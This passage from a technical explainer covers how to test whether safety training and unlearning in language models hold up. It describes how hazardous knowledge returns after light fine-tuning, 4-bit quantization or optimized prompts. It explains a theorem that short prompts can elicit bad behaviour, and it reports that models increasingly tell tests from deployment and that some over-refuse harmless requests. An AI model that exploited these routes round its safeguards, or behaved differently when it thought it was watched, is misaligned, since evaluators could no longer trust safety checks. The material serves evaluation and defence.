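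In their measurements, a classifier estimated how likely each answer to 700 new harmful prompts was to be harmful. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 safe answers cut the share of answers that scored above 0.4 from 43.0% to 35.0%. But the 90th percentile of the scores rose from 0.707 to 0.738, so the worst tenth of the answers looked slightly worse. On two other models, the same fine-tuning increased the share of harmful answers.

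To find prompts that always fail, a tester has to sample each prompt several times and report each prompt's violation rate separately. Taking more samples per prompt leaves fewer prompts that can be tested. Even a prompt that gives 30 clean answers could still have a violation rate of almost 10%. A sensible compromise is to sample many prompts a few times, then sample any prompt that produced a violation or a borderline answer hundreds of times.

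### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would pass the checks so far, so the tester also counts refusals of harmless requests, especially ones worded like harmful requests. The model fails if it refuses clearly more of these harmless requests than it did before training. Evasive answers and nonsense also count against it, so it helps to have people rate helpfulness, as the reviewers of OpenAI's safe-completion models did.

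Small test sets give imprecise results. SafeDPO's over-refusal rate of 12.4% on XSTest comes from 31 refusals of 250 safe prompts, which is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 17%. Precision matters because most real requests are harmless, so an over-refusal rate of 1% means roughly 10,000 needless refusals in a million requests.

Training on bad examples alone can produce failures that a search for refusal phrases would miss. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, the model picked it more than 90% of the time. When they asked for free-form answers instead, it wrote gibberish. Gibberish reveals nothing dangerous, but if the model also answers ordinary biology questions this way, it is useless to students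 and doctors.

### Other languages, formats and long conversations

The next step is to put the same harmful requests into forms that training didn't include. A tester can translate them, ask for the answer as a table or a scene in a play, or make the request after a long, harmless conversation. The tester should report the results for each form separately. If a model refuses the poison request in 19 languages but answers it in Welsh, an average over all 20 would show mostly refusals.

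Unlearning results can depend on the format of the text. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) compared several formats for the facts that a model should forget. Gradient ascent with a retain loss worked best when the training text and the test both used multiple-choice questions. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text, and its effect carried over better to related facts that weren't in the training text. Deeb and Roger also cite a case in which hand-written attacks got past an RMU model that had resisted many automated ones.

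Multiple-choice questions can miss hazardous knowledge that a model still has. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a model can choose the wrong letter and still reveal hazardous information in its explanation. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning for AI agents, criticizes common methods for assuming that a set of held-out questions and answers is enough to show what knowledge remains. An agent can also use that knowledge in a tool call or a file, so tests should cover those as well as its replies.

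Test prompts should also look like real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, which makes checks before release less reliable. A higher violation rate in real traffic than on similar test prompts would suggest this problem, and can be found only by continuing to sample outputs after release.

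### Repeated sampling

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If a prompt produces a violation with probability p, the chance of at least one violation in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1% and 128 attempts, this chance is 72%. A tester who uses greedy decoding sees only one answer per prompt and can miss this risk.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured it on the invented authors of the TOFU test. They sampled 200 answers to each question from models with 1 billion parameters and estimated how often at least one of k answers would contain the fact the model was supposed to forget:

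| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Never trained on these authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent, retrained on its own leaks | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

In the fourth row, a model that had never seen the authors also gave the right answer to 62.2% of the questions in 128 attempts, presumably by guessing such things as an author's field. NPO's 74.5% is only about 12 points higher, so it is less alarming than it looks. As with the poison recipe, though, a prohibition requires more than matching such a model.

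The NPO row also shows that leaks are spread unevenly across questions. If every question had the same 20.6% chance of leaking on each attempt, over 97% of them would leak at least once in 16 attempts. The measured figure is 55.8%, so the average must hide some questions that leak often and others that almost never do.

For the last row, the researchers repeatedly sampled the model's answers and added the ones that leaked to the bad examples. The result supports the earlier argument for sampling bad examples from the current model. But the new examples answered the same questions as the original forget set, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to other questions about the same authors.

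Sampling settings had a large effect on how much leaked. The results in the table come from sampling every token at its normal probability. When the researchers restricted each choice to the smallest set of tokens that together had 20% of the probability, extra attempts on TOFU revealed almost nothing new. Leaks often begin with one unlikely token, after which the rest of the sensitive answer becomes highly probable, so excluding unlikely tokens can stop the whole answer. A company that runs its own model can impose such a limit if it accepts less varied answers, but it can't impose one on people who download the weights.

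### After further training or compression

After a model's safety training, developers and customers often fine-tune it for a new task or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. If violations return after a harmless change, the earlier training had hidden the behavior without removing it.

Some tests at this stage measure what information a model retains, and others measure how it responds to requests for prohibited output. Labeling answers as bad is usually meant to change those responses, while research on unlearning mostly tests for retained information.

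#### Hazardous knowledge under NPO and DPO

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared negative-only and paired training in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They started with Zephyr-7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 write questions from texts on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They trained the NPO version with the correct hazardous answers as bad examples and added a retain loss on permitted material. They trained the DPO version on pairs that favored a refusal over the hazardous answer and pairs that favored helpful answers on permitted topics. They also tested a public RMU version of the same model.

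The test was the biology part of WMDP, with 1,273 questions. The researchers took whichever option the model gave the highest probability, so a polite refusal couldn't hide what it knew. Guessing would get 25% right. The last row gives scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, before any further changes:

| Test | Original model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, ordinary questions | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
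| After fine-tuning on 10 permitted examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| With specially optimized text in the prompt | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

The ten fine-tuning examples came from the retain set, which covers subjects such as general biology and excludes the hazardous material. They can't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of hazardous questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on them restored about two thirds of the accuracy removed by NPO, four fifths of that removed by DPO and nine tenths of that removed by RMU. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

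NPO was thus somewhat more durable than the other two methods, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. It also reduced general knowledge more than RMU did, though less than DPO. The experiment doesn't suggest that this weakness is specific to training on bad examples alone, because paired training with written refusals showed it to a greater degree.

#### A test for hidden facts

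Retraining a model on the forgotten material will always bring some of it back, since the model can learn it again, so this recovery doesn't show that the model had kept it. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They divide a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, into five parts, make the model unlearn all five, retrain it on four and test it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of another, so if accuracy on the fifth part recovers, the model must have kept those facts.

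Their strict standard for true removal is that the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way if the correct answer to a question had been different. The test can show that a method fails this standard but can't prove that a method meets it, because each fact might remain in the weights, hidden separately from the others.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 157 questions in each part. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and ordinary supervised training on wrong answers. Under all three methods, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, including hazardous ones. Applying the penalty only to the tokens that gave the year of an event made no significant difference.

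The results differed for random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model through fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, but it remained high for RMU. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning phase may be easier to remove than facts learned during pretraining, so TOFU, which uses fine-tuned facts, could make unlearning look more durable than it is. This matters for safety because a model's knowledge of chemistry comes mainly from pretraining.

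Deeb and Roger didn't test NPO, but they did test a supervised method with no negative loss, and it also left pretrained facts recoverable.

#### Compression

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually reduces quality only slightly. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested quantization on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books through gradient ascent or NPO, each combined with a term that preserved performance on other data. At full precision, these models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

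Rounding explains the effect. If the largest weight in a group is 1, the paper's 4-bit quantization rounds every weight in the group to the nearest multiple of 1/8. A weight that unlearning changed by 0.001 has only a 0.8% chance of crossing a rounding boundary, so it usually rounds to the same value it would have without unlearning. With 8 bits, the steps are 16 times finer and the chance rises to about 13%. Larger learning rates reduce the problem but can damage the model's other abilities.

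The rounding argument depends on the size of the weight changes, not the kind of label, so paired or supervised safety training that changes the weights only slightly could also be vulnerable. The main experiments covered only gradient ascent and NPO. In any case, testers should repeat the checks on the exact compressed version that users will run.

#### Loss of willingness

Studies of refusal show that conventional safety training has a similar weakness. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) found that later changes to six widely used models removed many of their refusals. One type of change did so while reducing general ability by only 2.2% on average. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au and colleagues (2026) report that NPO and DPO can also leave recognizable refusals around forgotten topics, which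 ordinary unlearning scores don't detect.

Even a small share of harmful data in further training can weaken a rule. In one of Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, a safety-trained model gave harmful answers to 35.0% of the test prompts. Fine-tuning it to classify film reviews raised the rate to 42.5% when harmful answers made up 5% of the data, and to 54.6% when they made up 50%. With their constraint on individual safety examples, the rates were 31.1% and 34.0%, respectively. A developer who controls the later fine-tuning can therefore protect the rule, but this doesn't help once other people can change the weights freely.

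### Can some prompt always elicit the behavior?

Each of these checks can find a violation, but none can prove that no prompt would cause one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that under certain assumptions such a prompt must exist. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two parts:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

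P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before the model reads any prompt. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds of the bad part to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more typical of the bad part therefore shifts the model toward that part. If each sentence of the prompt multiplies the ratio on the right by e^β, then n sentences multiply it by e^{βn}, and the bad part dominates once βn exceeds ln(1/α).

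The full theorem uses a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If the bad part's average score is at most γ after any prompt, some prompt brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, and its length need not exceed

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences. The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making bad behavior rarer gives surprisingly little protection. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) may lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Take α = e^{−18}, or about one in 66 million, with β = 5 and ε = 0.1. A prompt of five sentences is then enough. Making α another 1,000 times smaller adds only 1.4 sentences to the bound.

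They tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B chat, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. Prompts in that copy's style made the chat model lose its usual agreeable behavior after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The tests covered agreeableness and anti-immigration statements, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous instructions.

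#### Assumptions and replies

Besides a positive probability of bad output, the theorem requires the bad part of the model to stay bad after every prompt, and each further sentence to keep distinguishing it from the good part. For example, if a program gives the poison recipe at random once in a million answers, whatever the user writes, no prompt can raise that probability. Softmax ensures that a language model gives the recipe some probability, but not that the model contains the persistent bad part the theorem assumes. Real models respond strongly to context, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

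In practice, a limit on prompt length could exclude the prompts that the theorem describes, but the estimated lengths are too short for this to help much. Finding such a prompt may be hard because nobody can sample directly from the bad part, but the experiment succeeded with an imitation of it. In a conversation, the model's refusals are also evidence for the good part, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh them.

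Sampling several answers and returning the best-behaved one offers little protection under the same assumptions. Choosing among n answers adds (ln n)/β sentences to the bound, or 1.4 sentences for 1,000 answers at β = 5. This result assumes that the system always returns one of the answers, so it doesn't cover a filter that can withhold all of them. It also doesn't cover methods that change the model's internal activations while it runs, which Wolf and colleagues recommend exploring.

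The argument applies to any training that leaves α, the weight of the bad part, above zero, whether the labels are pairs, written refusals or single verdicts. The chat model in the experiment had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its estimated β was about five times that of the pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjectured that such training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. If training reduced α from one in a thousand to one in a billion and raised β from 2 to 10, the bad part would have a millionth of its former weight on ordinary prompts, but the prompt needed to make it take over would shrink from about 3.5 sentences to 2.1.
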